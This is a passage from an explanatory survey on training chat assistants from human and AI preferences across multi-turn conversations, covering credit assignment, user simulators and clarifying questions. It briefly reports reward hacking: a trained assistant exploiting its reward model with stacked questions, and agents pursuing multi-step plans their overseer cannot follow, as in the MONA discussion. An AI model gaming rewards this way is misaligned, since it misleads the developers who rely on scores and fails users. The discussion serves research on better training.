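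(k/2) × (1 + e^−k)/(1 − e^−k)

times as much average benefit as the learned one. That is 1.08 times for k = 1 and about 5 times for k = 10. Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum, especially once the training includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. These are worst cases, which real users may not resemble. But the pattern is the same as in the table: the more decisive people are, the less their choices show about how much they care.

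One remedy is to ask people how much better one response is, as well as which they prefer. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much annotators would pay to replace one response with another. This took annotators roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. The amount for one pair, in which the worse response did not answer the question, was almost fifty times the amount for another, in which both answers were accurate and differed mainly in style. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This is partly to be expected, since only the first model was trained on amounts, but assistants trained this way also scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

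In the Georgia example, users who meant the country would pay 0.1 to get the plan rather than the question, and the others would pay 0.3 to get the question rather than the plan. On average, the question correctly comes out ahead by 0.06. But this assumes that users know how both conversations would go. An annotator who sees only the text of the two responses may well offer to pay for the plan instead.

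### Perhaps judges already look ahead

The most serious reply to the argument is that judges may anticipate how the conversation would continue, even though they see only the two responses. A chess player can look at a position and prefer one move to another without waiting for the end of the game. If people compare responses in a similar way, their choices already take later turns into account.

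A simple game provides some evidence for this. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. The players then looked at pairs of short drives and said which they preferred. The dataset contains 1,812 choices by 50 people.

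The researchers compared two explanations of the choices. The usual one is that people prefer the drive that earned more money while they were watching. The other is that they prefer the drive with less regret, which is the negative of its advantage and measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible. The two explanations can predict opposite choices. For example, a car speeding towards a wall has lost no money yet, while a car that has just got past the wall has lost money by scraping it, but most people would rather be in the second car.

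Regret predicted the choices better. Its average loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for money earned and 0.69 for guessing. It typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice people made, compared with 54% for money earned. The difference is modest, but the researchers also found directly that, when the money earned was held equal, where a drive started and ended affected people's choices.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what this would mean for chatbots. If people choose between responses by their advantage, then

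P(A preferred to B) = σ(advantage(x, A) − advantage(x, B)) = σ(Q(x, A) − Q(x, B)).

V(x) cancels because both responses follow the same history. A reward model fitted to these choices therefore learns the differences in value. So an assistant that picks the highest-scoring response at every turn does what is best for the whole conversation, even though each training episode ends after one response.

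On this reading, the third premise is true but harmless. Training treats the score as the whole payoff, but the score already accounts for the later turns. The developers of ChatGPT and similar assistants would therefore have been reasonable to train for one response at a time, a decision that Knox and colleagues call unexplained. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) puts this reading to practical use by training a policy directly on choices understood as advantages, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

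There is even a case for keeping the training short-sighted, because an agent rewarded over many steps may find a long sequence of actions that raises its score in ways nobody intended. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each action on its own and adding an overseer's estimate of how much it improves the agent's prospects. The agent then has no reason to pursue plans that its overseer cannot follow, but it looks ahead only as well as the overseer does.

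### What a judge would have to predict

The van drivers knew the rules and the payoffs, had played the game, and could see the whole map. In most of these studies, each move also had a fixed result. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes people can recognise good play, which is less likely when people have little expertise. An annotator judging a stranger's conversation doesn't know what the user wants or will say next.

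The annotator also has to guess what the assistant will do next. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it continues, and that their choice can change depending on what they imagine. An annotator who expects the assistant to use the answer well will prefer the question about Georgia, while one who has had to repeat themselves to chatbots may prefer the plan.

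The advantage in the 2023 result assumes that the assistant behaves in the best possible way from then on. Real assistants do not, and *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises this approach for treating all the behaviour in the data as if it came from the best policy. If the assistant often ignores the user's answer, so that asking is worth only 0.8, then the plan, at 0.84, is the better response, and a judge who knows this assistant well should choose it.

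Asking the user questions can be a waste. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), assistants had to work out what a user was referring to. One assistant that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, while one that never asked was right 79.2% of the time. Because questions were penalized, the assistant that asked them received a reward of 0.486, compared with 0.584 for the one that never asked.

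The assistant also changes during training. Suppose it learns to use the answers to its questions properly, so that the value of asking rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The earlier choices were correct when people made them, but training on them now steers the assistant away from the better response. Developers can collect new comparisons as the assistant improves, but these are also based on the assistant people have just used, and training will change it again.

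Hidden differences between users can also remain a problem when users have foresight. Knox and colleagues' result assumes that all the choices come from the same underlying values. In the Georgia example, everyone looks ahead perfectly, but the better response can still lose because the majority chooses the other one.

It is also unclear whether developers can make judges look further ahead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They asked some people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The first question made people measurably more short-sighted than a neutral question did. The second moved them slightly towards judging by regret, but the effect was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only nine people, and those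 who got the neutral question already tended to look ahead, which left less room for improvement.

Training worked better in the delivery game, where people learned to calculate regret and used it, but they showed no clear change when the researchers moved them to a different game. The researchers suspect that the participants were tired. Nobody can calculate the regret of a chatbot's response, so instructions to annotators would have to ask something vaguer, such as which response they would rather continue from. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did have to continue from the response they picked, which gave them a reason to think ahead that annotators lack when they move straight on to a different conversation.

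### The history is already in the prompt

Another reply is that the assistant reads the entire conversation before each response. If an earlier answer went wrong, the mistake is in the history, and the reward model can favour a response that corrects it. Training on one response at a time therefore does teach the assistant to handle long conversations.

That makes wrong guesses less harmful but does not discourage them, because the assistant is scored well for a good second plan and is not penalized for the wrong guess, which belongs to a separate episode.

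Adding up the scores over the conversation does not reliably solve this problem, because the scores have no fixed zero point. If they are all around 100, every extra turn adds about 100, and the assistant gets the highest total by keeping the user talking. If they are negative, it gets the highest total by ending the conversation early. Knox and colleagues (2023) saw the same problem in simulated grid worlds. When the learned scores around a loop added up to more than zero, the best policy was to repeat the loop forever.

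Averaging the scores avoids rewarding extra turns, but it doesn't improve the scores themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports training an assistant in conversations with a simulated user, using the mean score of its responses as the reward. The assistant still learned to exploit the reward model, partly with the same tricks as under single-response training, such as piling several questions into one response and phrasing questions as a list of options. Training against a reward model can therefore lead an assistant to ask questions that score well without helping the user, as well as to ask too few.

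Developers could instead score the conversation only at the end, for instance by having people compare whole conversations, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024). But a single score doesn't show which response was responsible for it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) points out that the final score can't distinguish a good question in the middle of a conversation from a bad one.

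### Users can ask again

If users can quickly correct a wrong plan, guessing is often the right policy, and the preference for complete answers does little harm. An assistant that asked about every small ambiguity would also be tiresome to use. In the Georgia example, the plan becomes the better response if it is worth more than 0.75 to the users who have to correct it, or if more than three-quarters of users mean the country.

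How much this reply achieves depends on how well assistants recover from a wrong guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The models received either full instructions at the start or the same information spread over several messages from a simulated user. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information was spread out. The models tended to make assumptions early, attempt a complete solution too soon, and then rely on it too heavily.

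*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes these simulated users as "lazy" because they did not correct the model's wrong assumptions and simply supplied the next piece of information. The models often treated this as confirmation of their assumptions. A real user who writes "no, the state" would probably get a better result, so the 39% likely overstates the loss when users clearly correct the model. It is a better estimate for people who add details without noticing what the assistant has assumed.

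Single-response training may itself make it harder for a model to recover from a mistake. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems in one attempt. On nearly 70% of the questions they still got wrong after five attempts, the models gave the same wrong answer every time. These models learned from problems with checkable answers, not from people's choices, and "try again" gives a model no information about what went wrong. Still, they had been rewarded only for their first attempt and had become worse at revising it.

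The user must also notice that something is wrong before asking again. A traveller going to Atlanta will see at once that a plan full of Tbilisi restaurants is no use, but a student who believes a confident, wrong answer about working on a visa has no reason to send a second message.

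## Comparing whole conversations

A person choosing between two responses has to guess where each one leads. The most direct remedy is a conversation-level comparison, in which a judge reads two finished conversations that began from the same request and chooses the better one. Suppose a traveller asks for help planning a trip to Georgia, which could be the country or the US state. If the assistant asks which one the traveller means in one conversation and plans a trip to the wrong one in the other, the judge can read how each conversation turned out.

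The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, except that the two scores now belong to whole conversations, C and D:

P(C preferred to D) = σ(R(C) − R(D)).

The assistant, however, writes one response at a time, so training has to turn one judgment of ten responses into a signal for each response. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

### Dividing one verdict among many responses

The simplest method gives every response in a conversation the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a version in which the developer samples several conversations from one request, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one of four conversations succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every response in the successful conversation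 gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and every response in the others gets −0.58. A mistake that the assistant later repaired gets the same credit as the repair. If all four conversations succeed, or all four fail, every response gets zero credit and the assistant learns nothing from them.

A value function can divide the credit more finely. It is usually a second network, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts the final verdict. Developers train it on many conversations whose verdicts they know. The credit for a response is then roughly the change in the prediction from just before the response to just before the next one. Suppose the traveller's conversation has three responses, and the judge ends up preferring the rival conversation:

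| Response | Predicted chance of winning before | Predicted chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which Georgia | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Gives a good plan for the state | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Recommends a hotel that has closed | 0.75 | 0 (the verdict) | −0.75 |

The credits add up to −0.50, which is the verdict (0) minus the first prediction (0.50). If the credit had been shared equally, the question would have received as much blame as the closed hotel. Each credit estimates the response's advantage, which compares it with the assistant's average response at that point, not with the best one it could give.

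These estimates depend on the network's predictions, whose errors can accumulate over long conversations, according to *MICA* (2026). The alternative is to try several responses at every point and compare the results directly, but trying four responses at each of five turns would require 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations. *MICA* instead combines the rewards that followed a response with a comparison of immediate rewards across conversations. *EIBench* (2026), which trains assistants to help with emotional problems, assigns credit to each turn based on changes in a simulated user's emotional state.

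### A simulated classroom

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Google, 2024) reports the founding experiment in conversation-level training. Despite the paper's title, the experiment used no human feedback. The researchers had Gemini Ultra write lessons in which a teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis, to a student who prefers a particular way of learning. The teacher doesn't know the preference at the start, and some students become rude or anxious if the teacher ignores it. Asking early on how the student likes to learn may therefore make the rest of the lesson much better.

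The researchers trained two small T5 language models to imitate these lessons, one as the teacher and one as the student. They sampled pairs of lessons and had Gemini pick the better lesson in each pair. They told it to favour clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who felt free to ask questions and disagree.

For comparison, they also trained teachers on response-level choices. Gemini saw the lesson so far and two possible responses, and chose which would lead to the better interaction. According to the researchers, this is a common way to have people judge multi-turn conversations.

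Gemini Ultra then judged complete lessons by the trained teachers. Each figure is its average preference for the first method over 1,000 conversations.

| Method | Compared with | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level RLHF | Response-level RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ | Response-level RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ | Conversation-level RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
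| Response-level RLHF | Imitation only | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Conversation-level RLHF | Imitation only | 83.6% | 89.9% |

Conversation-level training did better than response-level training at both model sizes, though only slightly when the smaller model was trained with ordinary RLHF. The gap was wider at 3 billion parameters because conversation-level RLHF improved on imitation by more than it had at the smaller size, while response-level RLHF improved on imitation by less.

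MTPO-τ is the researchers' own method, a variant of Multi-turn Preference Optimization. It has no reward model. A preference model reads two finished conversations and gives the probability that the first is better, so it can represent circular preferences. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. To get there, the assistant competes with itself. The value of a response is

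Q(x, y) = average of [P(this conversation beats a fresh one) − α × (divergence from the starting model)].

The assistant itself generates the fresh conversation from the beginning, not from the current turn. A response that leaves a lesson with no good way to continue is therefore scored lower, even if the teacher does as well as possible afterwards. In MTPO-τ, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting policy, and the researchers suspect that MTPO-τ does better than plain MTPO because this mixture produces more varied conversations.

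The proof that the method converges to the equilibrium assumes that the method can set the probability of every response to every history separately. Real networks can't do this, and the experiments also left out one stabilising term. An equilibrium of preferences is still a kind of majority rule. In the Georgia example, 60% of users would prefer the conversation that opened with the plan.

In another test, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. Training directly on the price earned an average reward of 58.4. MTPO earned nearly as much, 57.1, using only which of two conversations had the higher price. When MTPO and conversation-level RLHF both learned from a stored set of comparisons, MTPO earned 58.6 and RLHF earned 53.2. A high price benefits the dealer, not the customer. Comparing whole conversations lets training account for later turns, but whoever sets the standard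 for comparison still decides whose benefit is rewarded.

The classroom results show that a small model can learn to give lessons that an AI judge prefers when it assesses the whole lesson, and that the same judge's forecasts about single responses are a poor substitute for those assessments. The results don't show that people would prefer the lessons, because Gemini Ultra supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept.

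### Why playing out the conversation did not help

Continuing the lesson from both responses and comparing the results did not seem to improve response-level training. The researchers tried this as a second response-level baseline, and a smaller AI judge, Flan-T5 XL, preferred its lessons to those of the simpler baseline only 48.5% of the time with RLHF and 49% of the time with a method that seeks an equilibrium. Conversation-level RLHF beat the RLHF version of this second baseline 59.2% of the time. These results suggest that the judge's inability to see ahead is not the only problem with response-level choices.

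The researchers offer three explanations for the weakness of response-level training, none of which they tested separately:

- The effect of one response on a whole conversation is hard to learn, so the models trained to predict it are inaccurate. The equilibrium method, which follows its preference model further from the starting policy, did worse than RLHF on the same kind of data.
- A label based on a played-out continuation goes out of date once training changes the assistant.
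- Response-level choices compare only responses to the same history. They can't show that a different opening would have avoided the situation altogether.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Regressing the Relative Future*. They also played out continuations, but kept generating new ones. Their method, REFUEL, lets the assistant talk to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, samples two responses there, and continues the conversation from each. A reward model scores both complete conversations. REFUEL attributes the difference in scores to the two sampled responses, because everything before them was the same. A single difference is noisy, but on average it equals the difference between the two responses' values under the current policy.

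The policy then learns to satisfy

(1/η) × [log(π_new(A)/π_old(A)) − log(π_new(B)/π_old(B))] = R(conversation after A) − R(conversation after B),

where η sets the size of the step. If the conversations score 0.9 and 0.4 and η is 1, the right side is 0.5, and training tries to multiply the odds of A against B by e^0.5, or about 1.65. REFUEL needs no value network, since the pair of continuations does its job.

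Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the same model without this training. The table shows win rates for REFUEL and for REBEL, the single-turn algorithm that REFUEL builds on. A stored history was already in the dataset, and a fresh history comes from the current assistant.

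| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL: last response only, stored histories | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL: last response only, fresh histories | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL: continuations, stored histories | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL: continuations, fresh histories | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this training | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

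Counting continuations and using fresh histories each added about two and a half points to the average. Each figure comes from 500 conversations, so a gap that small could be chance, but both changes also helped with DPO and a third algorithm. The model trained with the ordinary method (top row) did best of the trained models at the first turn, but by the fifth it no longer outperformed the untrained model. Its training used conversations that other models had begun, whereas in use it had to continue its own.

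REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one at the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model was better on average. As in the classroom study, both the users and the judge were language models.

### Training reward models on longer differences

Conversation-level training needs a reward model that can tell good conversations from bad ones, but most long pairs in the usual datasets differ only in the last response. Li and colleagues tried to address this in *MUSIC* by making pairs that differ throughout. They take the opening of an existing conversation and have Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, for up to five turns, playing both user and assistant. In one branch, the assistant answers normally. In the other, it invents a slightly different request at each turn and answers that instead. The transcript omits the invented requests, so it shows an assistant that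 repeatedly fails to answer what the user asked.

The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They then used it to pick the best of two, four or eight responses at each of three turns. Gemini rated the resulting conversations above those chosen by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the difference generally grew with the number of responses. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single responses, also rose, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

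This is useful, but it leaves the main problem unsolved, because the *MUSIC* pairs do not teach a reward model that a response can look worse and lead to something better, as a clarifying question may. Each response in the worse conversation is meant to be a bad answer to the message before it, so a judge of single responses could often spot it too. The same Gemini model also wrote the added pairs, simulated the user and judged the results.

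For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had 30 full-time human annotators judge conversations that mix text and images. Language models wrote both sides of the conversations. The annotators scored each turn, then the whole conversation, on nine qualities in all, such as whether the assistant kept track of the context and whether it finished the task. The dataset has 32,459 sets of preference annotations.

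The researchers compared two ways of training a reward model on these labels. A "prefix" model predicts which of two next responses people prefer after the same history. A "chain" model predicts which of two complete conversations they prefer, given only the same opening question. The prefix model captured people's preferences better, and the researchers conclude that modelling whole conversations directly often misses finer distinctions.

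This result is consistent with the classroom experiment, because Chen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human judgements, not how well an assistant behaves after training on them. Response-level labels can be easier to learn from because two responses to the same history isolate one difference, whereas two complete conversations may differ in many ways and a single label doesn't show which of them mattered. But response-level labels can still measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues also found that models trained on conversation-level preferences generalised to single turns better than models trained on single turns did to conversations, which suggests that judgements of whole conversations contain information missing from judgements of single responses.

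### People and AI systems as judges

People seem able to judge whole conversations fairly consistently. In Chen and colleagues' data, annotators agreed 81–84% of the time on qualities of the whole conversation and 83–86% of the time on qualities of single turns. Agreement on one conversation-level quality, whether the assistant recognised the crucial steps of the task, rose from 83.7% to 88.3% when annotators also wrote their reasons. Annotators scored every turn before judging the whole conversation, which probably helped them agree.

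Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, had six people choose between complete customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. Hidden instructions made the agent good, middling or bad at one thing: friendliness, clarity or resolving the customer's problem. In 150 pairs, the majority of three annotators picked the conversation meant to be better 73.3% of the time. This rose to 84.6% among the 104 pairs left after excluding those in which two AI judges saw no such difference.

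AI judges have improved, though comparisons across studies are rough. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, these models matched people's choices between whole conversations 51–55% of the time, barely better than chance. In *PADMÉ*, 25 models scored each conversation separately. On average, they gave the higher score to the conversation intended to be better 70.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 85.1% of the time. The *PADMÉ* pairs were easier because the researchers had built in a difference and kept only pairs where AI judges could detect it.

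The models in *PADMÉ* were right more often about friendliness (79.5%) than about whether the agent had resolved the problem (67.9%). This may be only because the hidden instructions changed the agent's tone more than its competence. But if the models really are better at judging friendliness, training on such verdicts would teach agents to be friendly more strongly than it would teach them to resolve problems.

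Results also depend on whether judges can call a tie. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) reports that human judges preferred a newly trained model to GPT-4o in over 70% of 77 dialogues, while an AI judge preferred it in only about 40%. The AI judge could call a tie and often did, but the people had to choose. Filtering can also skew the data. For *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five AI judges compared pairs of dialogues on ten qualities, and the researchers kept only pairs where all five gave consistent answers when the order was swapped. This removes errors, but probably also many of the close cases that a reward model most needs to learn.

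No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant on people's choices between whole conversations and then had people judge the result. The evidence from people is about how they judge conversations, while the evidence about training comes from AI judges.

### What each verdict costs

Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with 30 words from the user and 200 from the assistant. An annotator comparing two such conversations has to read 4,600 words, which takes about 20 minutes at an ordinary reading speed, so they can give about three verdicts an hour. If they already know the history and only have to read one message and two responses, they need less than two minutes and can give about thirty. Each verdict on whole conversations also has to provide the training signal for twenty responses instead of two.

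The user is best placed to judge which of two conversations was more helpful, but can't easily try both. Someone who has just fixed a laptop with one assistant's help no longer has the same problem to bring to another, and already knows the solution. In practice, an outsider usually reads the two transcripts and judges instead.

The conversations may also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. In one, the traveller mentions a small budget in the first message after the plan; in the other, the budget comes up only at the end, and the assistant has to start again. A simulator can give both users the same instructions, but their messages will still vary. These chance differences even out over many pairs, but reading many pairs is slow when each takes 20 minutes. Starting both conversations from a shared history, as REFUEL does, removes chance differences before the branch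 but not after it.

These costs may help explain why developers still collect judgements of single responses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes annotators who rated responses and compared each with a fixed alternative. Every two weeks, the developers collected new labels for the latest model version's responses to 200–300 prompts. Their automated comparisons kept only the user's first message from each conversation.

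### A verdict at the end is still an immediate rating

A judge who reads a whole conversation usually still doesn't know what happened afterwards. Suppose the student who asked about part-time work gets the confident wrong answer, asks two more questions about finding a job, and thanks the assistant. A judge who doesn't know the visa rules sees a quick answer, useful advice and a satisfied user, and has little reason to give the conversation a low rating.

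The classroom experiment has the same limitation. Gemini's instructions defined a good lesson by qualities other than the student's understanding of the topic. Even a judge assessing understanding would have had to rely on what the student said, since no one tested the student the following week.

For some tasks, the outcome can be checked as soon as the conversation ends. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* takes its reward from the final state of a database, which can show whether an agent made the right booking. A job applicant who gets help with a cover letter has no such record when the conversation ends. She may prefer that conversation to another, then change her mind when the employer replies.

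## Scoring a response by the conversation that follows it

If a whole conversation gets a single score, the developer has to work out which response the score reflects. The developer can avoid this by scoring one response at a time, based on how the conversation continues after it. A user simulator, a language model prompted to play the user, writes the user's messages in that continuation.

For the traveller who asks for a week in Georgia, the steps would be:

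1. The assistant writes a candidate response, such as a question about which Georgia the traveller means.
2. The simulator, which has a description of what the traveller wants, answers it.
3. The assistant responds, and the two continue for a fixed number of turns or until the simulator ends the conversation.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 several times from the same candidate, because both sides write something different each time.
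5. A program or an AI judge scores each conversation, and the candidate gets the average score.

This average estimates the candidate's value. Developers can use it as a reward, or compare the averages of two candidates to get a chosen and a rejected response for DPO.

An average of a few continuations is a rough estimate. Suppose the conversation succeeds 80% of the time after one response and 60% of the time after another. With three continuations each, the better response gets the higher average about 54% of the time, the two tie 30% of the time, and the worse one wins 15% of the time. These random errors even out over thousands of responses, but errors that the simulator makes every time remain.

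### Clarifying questions and the answers they lead to

Zhang and colleagues, who suspected that annotators undervalue clarifying questions, tested this idea on short factual questions from Google searches. Several annotators had already answered each question, and their answers sometimes differed because they had read it differently, as people can when a question mentions "football". The researchers treated each distinct answer as representing a user who read the question that way.

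For every search question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users who interpreted the search question differently replied to each clarifying question, and a model then answered each user. Each clarifying question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. The direct answer's score was the share of users for whom it was right.

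If three of five users mean the country of Georgia, a direct answer about the country scores 0.6 and a good clarifying question scores 1. With this scoring, the majority can no longer outvote the others, as it could when each user chose a response. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. But if 99 users in 100 mean the country, the direct answer scores 0.99 and the question still scores higher, even though 99 people have to answer a question that helps only one.

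The researchers trained three models to ask clarifying questions, first on examples and then with DPO. For DPO, they used either these labels or the scores of a reward model trained on ordinary response-level comparisons. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 is higher when a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

| Model | Answers directly | Asks: examples only | Asks: ordinary reward model | Asks: labels from the eventual answer |
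|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma, 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Models trained with the new labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained with the ordinary reward model. For Llama 3, training with the ordinary reward model gave slightly worse results than no preference training.

Some of the gain may come from hints by the simulated users. GPT-4 simulated the users in the tests and had access to the answer each one expected. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can give a clue without containing it. Scores also rose on unambiguous questions, which have only one answer (from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2). Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help more generally, but hints could produce the same result.

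They also trained models that could either ask or answer. The Llama 2 version agreed with people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was better at recognising when it could safely answer, meaning that the question was clear and its direct answer was correct (61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices). This is expected, because the training labels depend on whether asking helps this particular model.

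### A reward for writing, coding and mathematics

Most requests have no short answer to match. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, therefore built a score for whole conversations from three parts:

score = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score.

The reward for a response is the average score of its continuations. The score combines task success, a penalty for length, and an AI judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how engaged the assistant was. For code, task success means passing the tests, and for mathematics, it means reaching the known solution. For documents, it is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording overlaps with an existing article's.

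λ was 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents, so 1,000 tokens cost 0.5 in a coding conversation and 0.1 in a writing one. The researchers sampled three continuations for each response and looked two turns ahead. Scoring one response could therefore take twelve further messages, six from the simulated user and six from the assistant.

Here is how the reward might work for a coding request, with invented numbers:

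| First response | Continuation | Task success | Length penalty | Judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Writes code at once | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The question earns an average of 0.8 and the immediate code earns −0.1.

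Wu and colleagues give a real example of this. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One response gives a complete function, but the function also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other response asks which splitting method the user wants and how the function should handle errors.

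An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the complete function to the question. On task success alone, both responses scored zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. Under the full formula without any look-ahead, the question scored slightly higher because it was shorter and more engaging. Its lead was much larger when the score took in the next two or three turns, because the conversation that followed it ended in code that passed every test. The simulated user corrected some of the assumptions in the complete function, but the final code in that conversation was still wrong.

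### What the look-ahead added

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these rewards and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In conversations with simulated users, the trained model's pass rate for code was 13.0%, against 11.0% for the prompted model. Its accuracy in mathematics was 16.5% against 12.5%, and its BLEU score for documents was 36.8 against 35.0. The researchers report an average improvement of 18.5%, but this is relative to low starting scores.

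The judge's rating of engagement rose much more, by 46.3% on average. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the training rewarded asking questions and the judge was told to reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

A comparison of rewards on the document task gives better evidence for looking ahead. Three of the rewards scored only the response itself: an AI judge's opinion of its helpfulness, task success alone, and the full formula with no continuation. Rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead led to better documents and shorter conversations than those three. The last of the three used the same formula as the look-ahead rewards, so their gain over it must come from the continuations. A longer window generally helped, but the researchers chose two turns to save computing time.

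Fresh continuations helped a little, as they did with REFUEL. The model trained with DPO on stored conversations reached 12.3% in coding and 15.5% in mathematics. Further training on its own new conversations raised these figures to 13.0% and 16.5%.

### Two hundred people and a writing assistant

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Each person had at least eight turns with the assistant and rated the interaction every three turns.

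Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people took 10.4% less time. People using the trained assistant also took 15.6% less time than those using the prompted assistant, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose. A comparison of first responses could not have revealed this difference. Among people who used the trained assistant, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model.

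These results are the strongest evidence for the method because they come from people rather than another language model. But the participants were paid to complete at least eight turns, so they couldn't leave after two, as someone who just wants a draft might. They also rated documents they probably had no further use for.

Training also made the assistant ask when it had no need to. Wu and colleagues took the version trained only on coding and gave it questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. (These figures count whether the assistant asked or answered, not whether its answers were correct.)

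The trained assistant gained 36.6 percentage points on ambiguous questions and lost 18.1 on clear ones, so whether the training helps overall depends on how often users are unclear. If a needless clarifying question is as bad as a needless guess, the trained assistant does better overall only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. If a wrong guess wastes an hour of the user's time and a needless clarifying question wastes ten seconds, the trained assistant is better even when ambiguity is rare.

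### Simulated and real users

The rewards depend on the quality of the simulated conversations. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to play a user who makes "vague or incomplete demands" at first and reveals more later. They also gave it the finished document or solution that the user was supposed to want. Asking questions works well with such a user, who always has the missing information and hasn't yet given it. But a beginner who needs a text split into words may not know which method to choose, and an expert may have already named one in the first message.

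Simulators in other work have the opposite problem and are too forthcoming. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing airline and shop customers with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same service agent throughout. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. The simulators also gave more details at once and complained less.

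The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. An assistant trained with simulators would get little practice with people who are impatient or leave things out. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling the simulator to behave more like a person. The prompt made some habits more realistic but lowered the simulator's overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

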